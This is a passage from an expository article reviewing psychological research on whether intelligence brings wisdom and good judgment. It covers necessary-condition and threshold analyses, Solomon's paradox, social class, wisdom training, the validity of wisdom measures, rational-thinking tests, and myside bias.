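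The weak correlations nevertheless limit how sharp the triangle can be. Suppose both qualities run from 0 to 100 and people are spread evenly over the range of intelligence. If wisdom scores at each level of intelligence are spread evenly between 0 and a ceiling equal to that level, the dots fill a triangle and the correlation is about .65, far above anything in the meta-analysis. If the ceiling instead rises from 66 for the least intelligent people to 100 for the most intelligent, the correlation falls to about .20, close to the real figure for the Berlin paradigm. So if intelligence does set a ceiling on wisdom, the ceiling is probably high and rises gently.

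Necessary condition analysis is a method for finding such a ceiling. The researcher draws a line along the top of the cloud of dots. The effect size is the empty area above that line, as a share of the rectangle between the lowest and highest scores on both axes. An effect size of 0 means no empty area and therefore no constraint. It would be .50 in the perfect triangle and .17 in the version with the raised ceiling.

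In *What Are the Necessary Conditions for Wisdom?*, Dong and Fournier (2022), who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, applied the method to 298 participants. When wisdom was assessed with performance measures, the necessity effect of intelligence was about .16 to .18, a medium effect by the method's usual benchmarks. This is nearly the same size as the empty corner in the raised-ceiling example, so a weak correlation and a moderate necessity effect can describe the same data.

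Glück and Scherpf also found triangular relationships, which varied with age and the kind of intelligence. They gave the Berlin paradigm to 318 adolescents (15 to 20), younger adults (30 to 40) and older adults (60 to 70). Crystallized intelligence was necessary for wisdom in all three groups. Fluid intelligence was necessary only in the two younger groups, and only below a certain level. In their other study, with the 155 adults, crystallized intelligence was again necessary for wisdom on performance measures, and fluid intelligence may have been necessary in advanced old age.

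One plausible explanation is that young people have little experience and have to reason their way through problems, middle-aged people can rely on what they know, and in old age reasoning declines so far that it limits people again. But the researchers compared people of different ages at one time and did not follow anyone through life. Each of the three groups also had only about a hundred of the 318 participants.

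A more basic difficulty with empty corners is that few people are extreme in one way, and far fewer are extreme in two. If intelligence and wisdom were completely unrelated, we would still expect fewer than one person (about 0.7) among 298 to be in both the bottom twentieth for intelligence and the top twentieth for wisdom. That corner would usually look almost empty even though neither quality constrained the other.

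Researchers can guard against this by shuffling the wisdom scores among the participants thousands of times and checking how often the shuffled data leave an equally large gap. But shuffling only rules out that the two qualities are unrelated. A straight-line correlation of .20 would also reduce the number of people expected in the upper left corner, from 0.7 to 0.3, without any ceiling. To tell a necessary condition from a weak general tendency, researchers would need many more participants of low intelligence than these studies had.

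Even if low intelligence does limit wisdom scores, the limit might come from the test and not from wisdom itself. Someone with sound everyday judgment but a small vocabulary may struggle to give an answer that Berlin raters would score highly. Consistent with this, when Glück and Scherpf used self-report questionnaires, which require no speech, the relationship between wisdom and crystallized intelligence was linear instead of triangular.

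### A threshold?

A related idea, the threshold hypothesis, holds that average wisdom rises with intelligence at the low end and then levels off, so that people with an IQ of 140 are no wiser on average than people with an IQ of 110. This differs from the claim that intelligence is necessary for wisdom. A necessary condition limits the highest wisdom that people at each level of intelligence can reach, and this limit could keep rising all the way up the scale.

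Segmented regression tests this by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

wisdom = *a* + *b* × intelligence + *c* × (intelligence above the breakpoint)

The last term is zero below the breakpoint, so each extra point of intelligence there adds *b* to the predicted wisdom score. Above the breakpoint, each point adds *b* + *c*, so the line is flat if *c* cancels out *b*. The computer tries different breakpoints and keeps the one that fits the data best. The researcher then tests whether the slope really changes there.

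Dong and Fournier saw an apparent leveling-off near the population average for intelligence, but the change in slope was not statistically significant (*p* = .059). If the true relationship were a single straight line, a bend at least this large would turn up in about 6 percent of such samples, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff. That difference is unimportant, and the result is a reasonable motive for a larger study, but it doesn't establish a threshold. A bend is also hard to detect in a relationship this weak, because a flat stretch looks much like the rest of a line whose slope is barely above zero.

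If the bend is real, additional intelligence would bring no additional wisdom above the average, which would help explain why the correlations are so small. Half the population would be in that range, as would more than half of a typical sample of students and educated volunteers. The range correction would then understate the relationship in the whole population, because the people missing from the samples would be the ones for whom differences in intelligence matter most.

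## What does wise reasoning depend on besides intelligence?

Intelligence leaves most of the variation in wisdom scores unexplained. Researchers have tried to explain the rest by people's personality, age, place in society and immediate situation. Most of the evidence concerns personality, because wisdom researchers routinely give participants personality questionnaires. The evidence on situations comes from fewer people, but much of it is experimental, so it is better at identifying causes.

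### Personality and age

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits. The one most closely tied to wisdom is openness to experience, which covers curiosity, imagination and interest in unfamiliar ideas. Dong and colleagues averaged 70 correlations between openness and wisdom and arrived at .29, well above their figure of .115 for intelligence. But the correlations with personality depend heavily on how researchers measure wisdom:

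| Trait | Self-report measures of wisdom | Performance measures of wisdom |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .339 | .177 |
| Agreeableness (kindness, cooperativeness) | .275 | .039 |
| Extraversion | .258 | .029 |
| Conscientiousness | .204 | -.012 |
| Neuroticism (proneness to worry and low moods) | -.297 | -.046 |

People who rate themselves as wise also tend to rate themselves as kind, outgoing, organized and calm. When raters instead judge wisdom from people's answers to a dilemma, openness is the only personality trait still associated with it, and that association (.177) is only slightly stronger than the one for intelligence (.148).

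Overlap between questionnaires may explain part of the correlations in the self-report column. The SAWS, for example, has its own set of openness statements, and it correlates with openness at .448, more than any other wisdom measure does. Dong and colleagues also checked whether flattering self-descriptions explained the correlations. If they did, the wisdom scales most prone to flattering answers should correlate most strongly with desirable traits. No such pattern appeared, but the check relied on few studies, so it is inconclusive. Narcissists, who ought to be nearly the opposite of wise, did not score significantly lower on wisdom in the four samples that included a test of narcissism, which raises some doubt about the measures.

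Openness doesn't predict every performance measure either. It correlates at .212 with the Berlin paradigm and .130 with the Bremen paradigm, but at only .035 with Grossmann's wise-reasoning measure, too little to distinguish from zero. This is surprising, because people score higher on Grossmann's measure for seeing other points of view and expecting several outcomes. Openness and intelligence seem to be a small part of what helps people do well on his letters and newspaper articles.

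Some evidence suggests that openness comes before wisdom. *Early and Midlife Predictors of Wisdom and Subjective Well-Being in Old Age* draws on 60 years of data on 98 white male Harvard graduates born between 1915 and 1924. The men whom judges rated as more open in early adulthood rated themselves as wiser at about 80. Wisdom in old age can't have caused openness in youth, but these men were unusually privileged and rated their own wisdom.

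Age is almost unrelated to wisdom, with an average correlation of .042 across 98 samples. The correlation is slightly higher on Grossmann's measure (.109) and slightly negative within samples of old people (-.113). All these studies compared people of different ages at one time, so they can't separate the effects of aging from the effects of generation. Where scores on the 3D-WS decline in later life, Glück and Weststrate attribute most of the decline to the scale's cognitive dimension, since curiosity about life may fade with age even if compassion doesn't.

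### Solomon's paradox

People tend to reason more wisely about other people's social problems than about their own. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) named this tendency after King Solomon, because in the Bible people travel far to hear his judgments, but he makes disastrous choices in his own life.

The first experiment included 104 University of Michigan students in romantic relationships. A computer randomly assigned each student to imagine either that their own partner had admitted to having sex with a close friend of theirs, or that the same thing had happened to their best friend. The students thought about how the relationship would develop and then answered questions about their reasoning. For instance, they rated how important it was to get more information and to search for a compromise, and they listed the different outcomes they could foresee.

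Students who imagined a friend's trouble scored more than one standard deviation higher than students who imagined their own. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one thinking about a friend would have the higher score about 79 times in 100.

Grossmann and Kross suspected that a friend's problem is easier to reason about because it is further from the self. If so, self-distancing, or thinking about one's own problem as an outside observer would, should help. They tested this with the same story and another 120 students, in four groups. Two groups imagined that their own partner had been unfaithful, and two imagined that a friend's partner had. In each pair, one group thought it over using "I" and "me", and the other used a name and "he" or "she". A student called Anna who thought about her own relationship in the third person would ask herself why Anna was feeling this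 way.

The students who thought about their own problem as "I" scored lowest. Those who used their own names scored significantly higher, about as high as the students who thought about a friend.

In the third experiment, 469 American adults recruited online (267 aged 20 to 40 and 202 aged 60 to 80) considered a story about betrayal by someone close. Self-distancing helped again, but it accounted for only 1.5 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 6 percent among the students. People who used it still scored slightly below those who considered somebody else's problem (*p* = .071). The older adults were just as prone to Solomon's paradox as the younger ones. Earlier research had found older people wiser about strangers' conflicts. Grossmann's letters and articles describe such conflicts, which may be why his measure shows a small advantage for age.

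Grossmann and Kross's data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that self-distancing eliminates the gap between how wisely people reason about their own problems and about other people's. When they pooled the second and third experiments, the remaining gap was 0.15 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from -0.98 to 1.28. That interval includes gaps as large as the one in the first experiment.

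The questions also make it a little too easy to look wise about a friend's relationship. People usually know less about it than about their own, so they are right to want more information. And someone whose partner has cheated may have good reasons not to want a compromise.

Later studies found the same gap, but smaller. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 samples from six publications and found an average difference of 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42). This means a person thinking about someone else would score higher than a person thinking about themselves about 59 times in 100. Samples of more than 100 people averaged 0.22 and smaller ones 0.48. Small studies often exaggerate an effect when researchers publish mainly their successes, and six publications were too few to test for this, so 0.22 may be the better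 estimate. The gap was also much smaller when people filled in the SWIS (0.23) than when they answered questions like those in the original experiments (0.61).

The explanation from distance has some further support. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon’s Paradox*, found the gap again among 399 people, and differences in mood and self-transcendence statistically accounted for it. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* suggests that the gap may depend on culture, since a friend's quarrel may not feel distant to someone who sees close friends' concerns as their own. Among the Chinese participants in the meta-analysis, the gap was 0.45 for people who saw themselves as independent and 0.18 for people who saw themselves mainly through their relationships. But overall, the gap did not differ significantly between Eastern and Western samples.

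Some people may not need distance to reason wisely about their own conflicts. Huynh and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom in Virtue*, asked 623 people about their strategies for resolving conflicts and how much they cared about pursuing virtue, such as living up to personal ideals and contributing to others. Those who cared most about virtue endorsed wise strategies as strongly for their own conflicts as for other people's. A commitment to ideals may make people less narrowly concerned with themselves. However, all the answers were self-reports, and people who want to appear virtuous have a particular reason to describe their own conflicts favorably.

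### Social class

People with more education and money tend to do better on intelligence tests. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, Brienza and Grossmann (2017) predicted that people with less of both would reason more wisely about personal conflicts. They argued that people with few resources depend more on those around them, so they have more need to handle conflicts carefully.

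First, 2,145 Americans completed the SWIS online about a recent conflict with a friend or at work. People with higher education and income reported less wise reasoning, as did people in states with a higher average social class (a state-level correlation of -.39). A subset of 730 participants also compared their status with the other person's, and they reported less wise reasoning when their own status was higher. A supervisor might therefore reason more wisely about a dispute with her boss than about one with a trainee.

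In the second study, 199 adults from one county in Michigan took Grossmann's wise-reasoning measure, which used three letters to an advice columnist instead of self-report. Participants who had never attended college scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the rest, but the confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.82. Scores didn't differ significantly among people with some college, a degree or a postgraduate degree, so they didn't fall steadily with education. When the same participants discussed conflicts between groups in an unfamiliar country, education made no significant difference.

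Brienza and Grossmann obtained these results after controlling for the length of people's answers and their intelligence test scores. People who scored about one standard deviation higher on crystallized ability scored about 0.36 standard deviations higher on wise reasoning about the letters. Participants without college scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on crystallized tests than those with postgraduate degrees. A gap that large would lower their wise reasoning by about half a standard deviation, enough to cancel their advantage. So people without college reasoned more wisely than *equally knowledgeable* people with more education, but it doesn't follow that they reasoned more wisely overall.

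These opposite effects may help explain why Grossmann's measure has almost no overall correlation with intelligence. If education is associated with more knowledge but also with less careful reasoning about personal quarrels, the two effects could largely cancel out in a study that doesn't control for education.

### Can people learn to reason more wisely?

Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021), in *Training for Wisdom*, tested whether self-distancing could become a habit, beyond using one's own name for a minute in a laboratory. They asked 149 Canadian students and local residents to write a diary entry about one social event each day for four weeks. Half wrote about themselves in the third person and half used "I". A week before the diary began and a week after it ended, participants recalled a recent conflict and wrote down their thoughts. Raters who did not know which group each writer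 was in scored these accounts for wise reasoning.

The third-person group improved significantly more (*p* = .007) than the first-person group, which did not improve. But the groups' scores at the final session did not differ significantly (*p* = .32). The third-person writers had apparently started slightly lower and ended slightly higher.

The second experiment was larger and shorter, with 406 American and Canadian adults who kept an online diary for a week. It added a third group, which got no instructions about pronouns. A day after the diary ended, the third-person group reasoned more wisely than either of the others, though the effect was small (*r* = .08, *p* = .045). The other two groups also improved, by about half as much, so some of the gain must have come from keeping any diary or from repeating the task.

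Because raters scored the accounts, these two experiments are the best evidence that people can learn wise reasoning. They show little about how long it lasts, since the last accounts scored were written a week after the four-week diary ended and a day after the shorter one ended. In a survey a month after the four-week diary, the third-person writers reported warmer feelings toward people close to them in conflicts, but the survey relied on self-reports and measured feelings rather than reasoning.

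Far more research covers training in qualities that some psychologists count as parts of wisdom. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, Lee, Jeste and colleagues (2020) combined 57 randomized trials with 7,096 participants, some of whom had psychiatric or medical disorders. The trials tested ways to increase prosocial behavior (such as empathy and altruism), emotional regulation or spirituality, and almost half found a significant improvement. These results are encouraging if, as Glück thinks, wise behavior depends on handling strong feelings, but a program that makes people calmer or more spiritual may not make them better at judging a dispute.

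The most lasting result so far concerns intellectual humility. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) randomly assigned 400 people to one of two conversations with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In the first, the model explained intellectual humility, asked participants to apply it to specific situations and then to come up with their own, and questioned their assumptions along the way. The second conversation took as long but was unrelated to humility.

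On a six-item questionnaire with a 7-point scale, the first group's humility rose 0.19 points more than the second group's, a moderate effect of 0.46 standard deviations. The difference was just as large two weeks later. But most people changed little. Immediately after the conversation, 14.5 percent of the first group had improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 4.5 percent of the second.

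The weakness is the questionnaire, because participants who had just discussed the value of admitting one's limits knew which answers sounded good and may still have remembered two weeks later. The control group had no such hint. To find out whether the conversation changed how people reason, researchers would need to observe participants in an actual disagreement, or at least have raters score their answers to a dilemma.

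### A state as well as a trait

How wisely people reason can change while their intelligence stays the same. In one experiment, students randomly assigned to consider a friend's unfaithful partner reasoned more wisely than students assigned to consider their own. Random assignment gives groups about the same average intelligence, so intelligence can't explain the difference.

Wise reasoning also changes in ordinary life. Grossmann and Brienza report that one person's wise reasoning varies across several days at least as much as people's average levels differ from one another. Some of this variation is noise, because a few ratings of one day's quarrel are an imprecise measure, and some arises because some quarrels are harder than others. But some differences between people last. In the four-week diary experiment, the raters' scores before and after the diary correlated at .48. With that correlation,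 about 66 of every 100 people in the top half at the first session would be in the top half again at the second.

Some people generally reason more wisely than others, but wise reasoning is also partly a state that varies within the same person. A woman may give her friend excellent advice about a divorce and handle her own badly a day later, even though she is just as intelligent.

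## Do people who score as wise live and decide better?

Wisdom scores correlate weakly with intelligence, but so would scores on a test that measured nothing. We can therefore learn about good judgment from this weak correlation only if people with high wisdom scores judge better. Psychologists say a test has criterion validity when its scores predict the conduct or outcome they are meant to predict. Wisdom researchers have mostly checked whether scores predict well-being, because a wise person should know how to live, and have less often checked whether they predict what people do.

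### Wisdom and well-being

*A route to well-being* (Grossmann et al., 2013) compared wise reasoning with intelligence in a random sample of 241 American adults. Participants talked about social conflicts, and coders rated how much they used wise reasoning strategies. Those who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had fewer negative feelings, brooded less and had better relationships. They also used more positive words relative to negative ones, and lived longer. These links held when the researchers controlled for socioeconomic factors, verbal ability and several personality traits. Intelligence was unrelated to well-being.

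*Looking Beyond Linear* (Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf, 2022) reports modest correlations between wise reasoning and life satisfaction (.17), negative feelings (-.27) and brooding (-.33), and almost none with positive feelings (.01). If two people were chosen at random, the wiser reasoner would be more satisfied with life about 55 times in 100 and would brood less about 61 times in 100.

One clear strength of the study is that coders judged the reasoning while participants rated their own lives, so a habit of flattering self-description can't have produced the correlations. The result for positive words is less convincing, because the words came from participants' own accounts of the conflicts. Someone who expects a compromise is scored as wiser and will naturally use more positive words too. The result for longevity covers only five years, in which few people in a sample this size are likely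 to have died.

Happiness might also make wise reasoning easier, because someone who isn't brooding has more attention for a spouse's point of view. Grossmann and Brienza cite national data in which Americans who were intellectually humble, expected change and considered different perspectives became more satisfied with life, and had more positive emotions, over the following 20 years. That is some evidence that wisdom comes first, though a third factor, such as a good marriage, could still promote both.

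When Dong and colleagues averaged the correlations from many studies, performance measures of wisdom did much worse than questionnaires:

| Kind of well-being | Performance measures | Self-report measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic (pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life) | .082 | .325 |
| Eudaimonic (living a meaningful life and fulfilling one's potential) | .112 | .375 |
| Eudaimonic, adjustment only (such as self-acceptance and good relationships) | .066 | .414 |
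| Eudaimonic, growth only (personal growth and purpose) | .231 | .394 |

Grossmann's measure had an average correlation close to zero with hedonic well-being (-.009, confidence interval -.161 to .142), so the encouraging results of 2013 are not typical of studies that use it.

Performance measures of wisdom correlate most strongly with growth, but growth may be less an outcome of wisdom than a part of it. One statement on the usual growth scale, for example, is about valuing new experiences that make people rethink themselves and the world. People who are open to experience will agree with that, and they also do somewhat better on Berlin problems. Zacher and Staudinger (2018) report in *Wisdom and Well-Being* that growth was the only one of six aspects of well-being that correlated with Berlin scores among the 125 adults who took Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes's large battery of tests. None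 of the six predicted Berlin scores once the analysis included openness and psychological mindedness.

### Why questionnaires give larger figures

Self-report wisdom scales correlate with well-being about three to four times as strongly as performance measures do. One reason may be that the same person rates both their wisdom and their well-being, and people who generally describe themselves favorably will report being both wise and happy. If two questionnaires each correlated at .57 with this tendency and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at .57 × .57, or .325, which is enough to account for the entire correlation with hedonic well-being.

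Another possibility is that the questionnaires cover different qualities. Many of them ask about warmth and inner peace, which may contribute more to happiness than clear thinking does. Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf could separate the two explanations because their 155 Austrian participants completed two questionnaires and two interviews, and one of the interviews covered feelings as well as thinking. In that interview, participants described one of the hardest experiences of their lives, and raters scored the accounts for qualities such as empathy and emotion regulation.

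These ratings correlated with well-being much more weakly than the questionnaires did, though the correlations should have been about equal if content were what mattered. Rated emotion regulation correlated with life satisfaction at .09 and rated empathy at .03, compared with .40 for the ASTI. Disagreement among raters doesn't explain the gap, since correcting for it would raise the .09 only to about .13. Across 42 correlations between parts of the wisdom measures and well-being, those from questionnaires were much higher than those from interviews, but those for parts about thinking and parts about feeling didn't differ significantly.

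Dong and colleagues still doubt that self-flattery explains everything. They formally checked this for personality traits but not for well-being, where their averages allow only a rough check. In the table below, social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good.

| Scale | Correlation with social desirability | With hedonic well-being | With eudaimonic well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
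| SWIS | .007 | .211 | no figure |
| SAWS | .102 | .263 | .308 |
| ASTI | .261 | .354 | .382 |
| 3D-WS | .269 | .321 | .407 |

The two scales most prone to flattering answers also have the highest correlations with well-being, so self-flattery probably inflates the figures. But the SWIS, on which people answer questions about one real conflict, is almost free of this problem and still correlates at .211. Four scales are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that self-reported wisdom has some real connection with how people feel about their lives, though a weaker one than .33 or .38.

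Glück and colleagues also argue against using correlations here, because people can be happy in many ways without being wise. In their scatterplots for the two interviews, nobody combined high wisdom with low well-being. They conclude that wise people live well even though they think more about the dark side of life. But as in the studies of intelligence as a necessary condition, that corner of the plot would look almost empty even if wisdom and well-being were unrelated. Among the 155 people, we would then expect only about 0.4 to be in both the top 5% for wisdom and the bottom 5% for well-being.

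Well-being may be a poor test of judgment. In a study of 293 adults that Zacher and Staudinger describe, people with high Berlin scores reported fewer negative feelings but also fewer positive ones, and were more often interested and inspired. They may have seen their lives more realistically. Well-being also depends on things other than judgment. Someone may be content just because they are healthy, and a nurse who makes excellent decisions on a hospice ward may still go home sad.

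### Cooperation

Economic games come closer to testing how people behave, because players have to choose. In a public goods game, four players might receive $10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each player leaves with $20. But a player who keeps her $10 while the other three contribute theirs leaves with $25, so each player has a reason not to contribute.

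Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel ran three experiments for *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* (2017) to test whether time to think makes people more selfish in such situations. The experiments had more than 1,000 participants in all, according to the University of Waterloo, where the researchers worked. According to the university's summary, *Want to co-operate effectively?* (2017), people who focused on their own immediate experience could become less cooperative when they had time to deliberate, while wise reasoners kept cooperating.

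This is better evidence than a mood questionnaire because it is about what people did. It also fits the idea that thinking harder doesn't by itself lead to better conduct, because some people use the extra time to work out what is best for themselves.

However, people can cooperate without using good judgment. A player who puts in $10 when the other three put in nothing leaves with $5, while the others leave with $15 each. Whether it was wise to contribute depends on what she could have known about them and how much she should care about their gains. For researchers who include concern for others in wisdom, the experiments show that wise reasoning is associated with one kind of behavior it should be associated with, but not that wise reasoners are better at working out whom to trust.

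### Reputation and profession

Another way to test a wisdom measure is to give it to people whom others have nominated as wise. Nominators can draw on years of observing a person's behavior, which no laboratory task can match. The averages that Glück and colleagues report for the Carinthian study imply that a randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen comparison participant about 65 times in 100 on the Berlin problem and 74 times in 100 on the ASTI.

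But 38 percent of the nominees had a university degree, compared with 8.5 percent of the Berlin comparison group. Educated people may get nominated because they speak well, and may do well in a Berlin interview for the same reason. That would explain why controlling for education and vocabulary weakened the Berlin result.

Being nominated as wise may also reflect general admiration. Zacher and Staudinger summarize a study of 66 people nominated as wise, 84 nominated as creative and 92 others. Both the wise and the creative nominees were more satisfied with their lives than the others.

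The Carinthian study also tested whether people with higher Berlin scores talk more wisely about their own lives. Separate raters judged how wisely participants talked about a serious conflict and a very difficult event they had been through. Berlin scores correlated with these ratings at .22 for the conflict and .20 for the event, the second just short of statistical significance. People who are thoughtful about a stranger's problems are thus only slightly more likely to be thoughtful about their own. The ratings also cover only how people talked about these experiences afterward, not how they behaved at the time.

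Clinical psychologists are the main professional group known to score higher on the Berlin test. They should know more about life problems than most people, so a failure to score higher would have counted against the test. But talking through such problems is their job, so the comparison would mean more if the clients of higher-scoring psychologists also recovered more often.

Evidence about the quality of decisions is even thinner. Grossmann and Brienza argue that wise reasoning improves leadership, citing Anne Mulcahy, who took over Xerox in the early 2000s. Her advisers wanted her to declare bankruptcy, but she met with the company's stakeholders, apologized for past mistakes and kept it going. Their example of foolishness is Martin Winterkorn, who led Volkswagen during its diesel fraud and denied any wrongdoing. Neither leader took a wisdom test, and Grossmann and Brienza chose them already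 knowing how things had turned out. Mulcahy's decision might have been called stubborn if Xerox had collapsed.

Each type of measure has some criterion validity, but they correlate with different things. Questionnaires predict how satisfied people say they are, though the strength of this link is uncertain because both are self-reported. Wise reasoning is linked to cooperation, but only inconsistently to well-being. People with a reputation or training for wisdom score higher on the Berlin paradigm, though partly because they are educated and articulate. Scores on the Bremen paradigm correlate with personal growth (about .30) but with little else.

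### Do raters just reward answers that sound balanced?

These results still leave room to doubt that performance measures capture good judgment. Raters see only people's words, and they give credit for mentioning several perspectives, admitting uncertainty and, in Grossmann's measure, predicting or valuing compromise. A person could learn to talk like this without judging any better, and in some situations a balanced answer is wrong.

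Suppose a woman writes to an advice columnist that her brother, who manages their elderly mother's money, has been moving some of it into his own account and says he deserves it for his trouble. One reader answers that she should call the bank today and get a lawyer. Another says that the brother may feel unappreciated, that nobody outside the family knows the full story, that feelings may cool, and that she and her brother could agree on a monthly sum. The second answer would score higher on Grossmann's criteria, but the mother would keep losing money.

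The objection is stronger for some criteria than for others. A participant can consider the brother's point of view, admit to not knowing whether the mother agreed to the payments, and still conclude that the payments must stop until someone finds out. That answer would score well on considering perspectives and recognizing uncertainty, and would lose credit only on compromise, where the scoring seems most open to challenge. The Berlin criteria don't mention compromise, but a rater who looks for tolerance of other people's values could make a similar mistake.

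Wisdom also seems harder to fake than the skeptic supposes, since some people did worse when Glück and Baltes explicitly asked them for a wise response. Someone who knew the scoring criteria might still find it easy. Untrained readers tend to agree with trained raters, but this is weak evidence that the scores measure wisdom, since both groups may like the same balanced tone.

Defenders of these measures reply that the only option is to score how people reason. Grossmann and Brienza point out that social problems have too many unknowns for any formula to solve, and that wise reasoning doesn't necessarily favor a single solution. A rater who marked answers right or wrong would only impose a personal opinion about the marriage or the farm. Outcomes can also mislead, because a sensible decision may turn out badly by chance.

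This reply is convincing for a single case but not for many. Nobody can say whether a mediator handled one divorce correctly, but researchers could follow 200 divorces, count how many agreements still hold two years later, and ask both parties whether they think the terms were fair. Luck largely averages out over that many cases. If mediators with high wisdom scores did better, that would support the scoring criteria without relying on anyone's opinion of which answers sound wise. If those who scored high on compromise produced agreements that soon failed, researchers would have a reason to drop that criterion. Dong and colleagues mention success in negotiation as a topic that performance measures would be suited to studying.

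Researchers could run an even simpler test with Grossmann's measure. Participants already predict how a conflict will unfold, but coders score only the reasoning behind the prediction. Researchers could use real conflicts that have since ended and that participants haven't heard of, then check whether people who reason more wisely also make correct predictions more often.

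## Does intelligence bring good judgment when judgment is measured in other ways?

Wisdom tests pose problems that have no correct answer, and the scores raters give correlate with intelligence at only about .15. Other psychologists measure judgment with questions whose answers they can check against the rules of logic and probability or against later events. Intelligence matters more on most of these tests, and a great deal on some. But it hardly matters when researchers measure how evenly people treat the arguments for and against their own opinions.

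Judgment may track intelligence when someone can check the answer, but much less when the task is to be fair to a view or interest other than one's own. This pattern would reconcile these results.

### Tests of rational thinking

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak argue that intelligence tests leave out much of what makes thinking rational. They define rationality as holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that serve sensible goals. They built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) to measure what intelligence tests leave out. Its 20 subtests cover areas such as probability, scientific reasoning, financial knowledge and willingness to wait for a larger reward.

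In one kind of test item, people win a prize if they draw a black marble, and they choose which of two trays to draw from. The small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them black, and the large tray holds 100, 8 of them black. Many people choose the large tray because eight black marbles look better than one, although the chance of winning is 8 percent with the large tray and 10 percent with the small one.

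Stanovich, West and Toplak report in their book on the test, *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), that total CART scores correlate with cognitive ability at about .70. This means that the two share about half their variation, and that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would get the higher CART score about 75 times in 100. Different intelligence tests often correlate with one another only a little more strongly.

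Much of the CART resembles an intelligence test, which helps explain the figure. According to Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the Rationality Quotient* (2017), a reader's summary of the book, a much shorter test of only the questions on probability and scientific reasoning correlates at .88 with the full score. People who are good at mathematics will do well on such questions. The short test still added something to the prediction after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability and open-minded thinking, so the CART isn't simply an intelligence test.

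Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff took a similar approach in 2007 with Adult Decision-Making Competence, a set of tasks meant to assess how well people make decisions. One task tests whether people can abandon an investment they can't recover. In one item, a buyer has made a nonrefundable payment of $100 toward a $200 ring when a shop across the street offers the same ring for $90. The buyer should switch, because finishing the payments would cost another $100 and the second shop's ring costs $90.

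People who do well on these tasks also tend to do well on intelligence tests, but the tasks seem to draw on different skills. Older adults do worse than younger ones at applying a complicated rule to choose among several products, yet they do at least as well at walking away from a bad investment. Having wasted money before may help people abandon a bad investment as much as quick reasoning does.

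Bruine de Bruin and her co-authors also gave participants a checklist of bad outcomes that better decisions might have prevented, from throwing out spoiled groceries to spending a night in jail. People with higher scores reported fewer of these outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and demographic differences. The test therefore has some criterion validity of its own, and it is more concrete than that of most wisdom tests. However, the outcomes are self-reported, and some depend on luck or money as well as on decisions. The skill also seems to last, since Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Decision Making Competence*, compared two versions of the test in an 11-year study and concluded that the measures are robust.

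### Myside bias

Stanovich and his colleagues also found that intelligence barely predicts one part of rational thinking, avoiding myside bias. Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate evidence, produce arguments and test ideas in a way that favors one's own opinions. In one task, Toplak and Stanovich told university students that a year of their education cost $12,000, of which students paid about $3,500 and taxpayers paid the rest. The students then wrote down arguments for and against charging students the full cost. They produced more arguments for the side they already agreed with, and the size of this imbalance did not correlate with their cognitive ability.

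*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews several such results. In early work by David Perkins, more intelligent people thought of more arguments in total, but intelligence was much less related to how many arguments they found against their own position. Paul Klaczynski gave people flawed experiments to criticize. Those with better verbal ability wrote better criticisms, whether or not they liked the experiment's conclusion, but they were just as inclined as everyone else to be less critical when they liked the conclusion.

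Stanovich and West hid the purpose of another experiment more thoroughly. They told one group of Americans that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78 percent said yes. A second group read that the Ford Explorer was equally dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban. In that group, 51 percent supported the German ban. The gap was no smaller among participants above the median for intelligence than among those below it. Some may have been reluctant to tell another country what to do, but that would be a strange reason to allow such a dangerous car.

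Most of these participants were university students, whose narrow range of intelligence lowers the correlations. The way researchers calculate bias lowers them further. The imbalance in the tuition task is a difference between two counts, and differences are less reliable than the numbers that go into them. If each count has a reliability of *R* and the two correlate at *r*, and they vary equally, the reliability of the difference is

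(*R* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

With a reliability of .70 and a correlation of .50, this comes to only .40. If the intelligence test has a reliability of .85, a true correlation of .30 between intelligence and fairness would then show up as about .17. So the real relationship may be weak rather than absent. It is unlikely to be strong, because Stanovich and his colleagues often found correlations of zero, and on 15 policy questions the more able students never showed less bias than the others.

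### Numbers and political loyalty

Intelligence might even make myside bias worse, because a clever person is better at finding reasons to reject unwelcome evidence. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on 1,111 American adults. They measured the participants' numeracy, or skill with numbers, and then randomly gave each person one of four small tables of invented data.

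Two of the tables concerned a skin cream and two concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were the same throughout, but the researchers swapped the column labels so that the correct conclusion differed. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* works through a similar example:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
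| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

To get the answer, participants had to work out the percentages in the last column for themselves. The percentages show that crime was less likely to rise with gun control, although at a glance it seems more likely because 223 is much more than 107.

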